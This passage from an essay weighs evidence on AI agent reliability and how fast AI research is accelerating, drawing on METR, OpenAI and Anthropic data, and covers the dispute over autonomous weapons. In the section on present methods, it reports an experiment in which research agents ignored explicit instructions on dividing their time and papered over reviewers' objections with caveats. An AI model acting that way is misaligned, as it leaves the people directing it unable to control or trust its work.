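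Waymo's record shows that engineers can make a system reliable enough for a narrow job, but that it can take a long time. About 12 years passed between Karpathy's faultless ride and June 2026, when Waymo had reached 271 million driverless miles. An agent for prescription renewals could take less time, because developers can test it on stored records and don't have to build a car.

### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

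In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He calculated, from figures on how often agents succeed at tasks for staff inside OpenAI and Google, that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

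Naam compared these with horizons that forecasters infer from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extending that pattern gives OpenAI a horizon of about nine hours, 33 times as long as its real one, and Google a horizon of about six hours, 41 times as long as its real one. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

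OpenAI presents its own data more favourably. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), it published an update on 18 November with success rates for two lengths of task. The last two rows below are rough estimates made by fitting METR's logistic curve to those rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
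|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. So OpenAI can report rapid progress and Naam slow progress from much the same data. Two data points are too few to determine a curve, and the 80% figures extrapolate it to tasks far shorter than those in the table. But if the pattern is real, it is wrong to assume that the horizons for all success rates lengthen together on real work.

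Differences between kinds of work may explain the pattern. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 35% of those that involved launching a training run and 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. An agent that always failed at a quarter of its requests could never exceed 75% overall, however short the tasks were. The clinics would give their agent only one kind of work, so its success rate there could be much higher or lower than an average across different kinds.

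Part of Naam's gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that would take a new employee or contractor two hours if they didn't know the project. An expert who knows it might need as little as a tenth of that time, according to estimates Naam cites. Dividing his factor of 33 by ten leaves a gap of 3.3. If real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, that gap would close in about six months, compared with about 18 months without the correction. Naam's strongest reply is his evidence that the 80% horizon at OpenAI isn't growing nearly that fast.

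OpenAI's success rates are an imperfect measure of ability too. The company warns that its researchers changed which tasks they gave agents, so some of the improvement may come from people choosing tasks better. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder work, which would hide some progress. In its September post, OpenAI said that an AI classifier judged success and that tasks with uncertain outcomes were excluded. A task with a silent error that the classifier missed would have counted as a success. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

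Customers' spending is some evidence that the gains carry over to real work. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's researchers also value agents highly. In October, the median researcher's daily use of them was worth $2,400 at list prices. In a small poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help combined with a 2024 model.

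Human review can make even an unreliable agent worth paying for, as it has with coding assistants. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Spending on agents therefore shows that they are useful under supervision, but it gives little evidence of how they would perform without it.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

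METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for rapid progress. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times as fast.

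The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Infobae (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

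METR's finding doesn't contradict Naam's argument. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate real improvement. METR also learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's own August figures are similar. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's update, none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

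In informal polls, staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains, saying the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

Outsiders can't check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

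In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

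Faster progress on well-specified tasks is a reason for the hypothetical clinics to repeat their tests more often, but they can't work out an error rate from it. If a supplier releases new models twice as often, the clinics also have half as much time to gather evidence about each one.

### Whether present methods are enough

Some researchers think that no amount of progress on language models will produce dependable agents. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that these models learn to predict text without learning how the world responds to actions. He also argues that the small chance of error in each word accumulates as the output gets longer. He would instead build systems that learn an internal model of the world and use it to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. When choosing a drug dose, such a system would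 estimate how the dose would affect the patient, rather than produce the text that usually follows similar medical records.

LeCun's multiplication argument applies the *p*ⁿ formula to words, so it also leaves out error correction, such as the voting used to solve the million-move puzzle. His argument about world models is harder to test, because a language model that makes good predictions about patients might have learned something about how drugs work, or it might still fail on unusual cases.

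Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, has a related objection. As Patel describes it in the interview with Karpathy, Sutton thinks an intelligent system should learn from its own experience, as animals do, instead of starting from vast amounts of human writing. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has built that ability in. He sees training on internet text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution.

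Karpathy's position is between the two camps. He thinks agents lack several abilities, including continual learning, but that researchers can solve these problems in about a decade, an estimate he bases on intuition. One of his early projects at OpenAI tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It failed because the agent acted at random and almost never earned a reward to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, which supply the understanding his agent lacked. A method can therefore look hopeless until someone adds the missing part, but nobody can be sure in advance what that part is or how long it will take to find.

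The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect much more from current methods. In November 2025, OpenAI said its systems were closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI confident AI will make significant discoveries by 2028 and beyond*. It now aims to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. By its own measurements, it reached its earlier goal of a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, but added that it might take much longer.

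METR's review at Anthropic gives this view some support. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

The main evidence on the other side concerns judgement. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues, describes an experiment in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, spent less than half of their budget for model use and ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time. When AI reviews pointed out problems,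 the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that agents had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Yet several of these failures would be serious in a clinic, especially not following plain instructions. OpenAI's researchers also report that agents have weak judgement, and they credit people with nearly all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The exceptions came in early training of the newer model, where one researcher credited the company's coding agent, Codex, with important insights. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

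Marcus thinks much of the recent progress comes from adding conventional software to language models, such as programs that run code and check results, rather than from making the models larger. If he is right, the division between old and new methods is less clear, because developers are already changing the method. Those who expect steady progress may then get it for reasons they didn't predict. The clinics don't need to settle what caused the progress, because they would test the whole system, including its checks.

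### Fully autonomous weapons

Anthropic expects rapid progress in AI, but in February 2026 it stated that the most capable models available, including its own, were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. The US Defense Department wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but doesn't always require a person to approve each attack.

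A judge issued a preliminary injunction in the dispute on 26 March, as Zvi reported in *AI #162*. The case couldn't settle whether the models are reliable enough, because the two sides disagreed largely about who should set the limits. Anthropic based its argument on what its models can do, while the Department argued that the law and military commanders should decide how to use them, not a supplier.

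There is a serious case for some automatic weapons, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Navies therefore already have guns that can fire without waiting for a person. But these guns do a narrow job against a distinctive target. A general model that chose targets on land would have to tell fighters from civilians while the enemy tried to mislead it.

When targets are rare, a weapon needs a much lower error rate than it first appears to. If one vehicle in 1,000 on a road is hostile, and a weapon recognises every hostile vehicle but mistakes one harmless vehicle in 1,000 for a hostile one, it would classify about 99.9% of vehicles correctly. Yet out of 100,000 vehicles, it would select about 200 as targets, and half of those would be harmless. Testing would also be harder than in the clinics, because no archive of past decisions can include an enemy's next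 deception, and nobody can reverse an attack.

### Different questions and different interests

Some of these disagreements disappear once people specify the job. An automated researcher may need only one success, like a programmer who keeps the best of five runs. thezvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, so thousands of failed attempts would do no harm.

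Replacing a worker and making decisions without supervision are different tests. An employer might accept an agent that makes as many mistakes as the employee did, especially if colleagues still check the work. An agent that decides alone needs a low rate of serious errors on every kind of case it accepts. An engineer can therefore expect automated AI research by 2028 and still refuse to let the same model renew prescriptions without supervision.

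Some people in this dispute also have a reason to favour one answer. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents, and rapid progress makes both companies more attractive to investors. When METR published its findings, Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest ever sale of shares to the public. But commercial interest doesn't explain everything they do. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

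METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies let it use their models for free, and it needs their cooperation to see internal data. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, and Marcus has long promoted systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Naam and Marcus both publish newsletters that gain readers from disputes like this one. Karpathy attributes much of the overconfidence in AI forecasts to fundraising and attention-seeking. These interests are good reasons to prefer published data to predictions from either side, a point Naam makes when he criticises Anthropic's redactions.

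### Forecasts that have already failed

The original *AI 2027* scenario was far too optimistic about how well AI agents would work independently. It predicted that by late 2026 they would complete tasks that take people months, but OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them. The blogger Zvi calculates that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the same scenario, which would mean the scenario was slightly too cautious about how much AI would speed up research.

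Other forecasts were too low. Zvi reports that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate of the speed-up was about two times, with 1.3 near the bottom of its plausible range. OpenAI predicted in November 2025 that AI would make only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. That prediction was much too cautious if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis stands.

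Karpathy's description of agents in October 2025 is also out of date. He told Patel that people didn't use agents in place of employees or interns because the agents "just don't work". A year later, OpenAI's researchers were each running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays every day. His forecast of a decade and his claim that each additional nine of reliability takes as much work as the last remain untested, because neither the companies nor METR have published success rates of 99% or above on real work.
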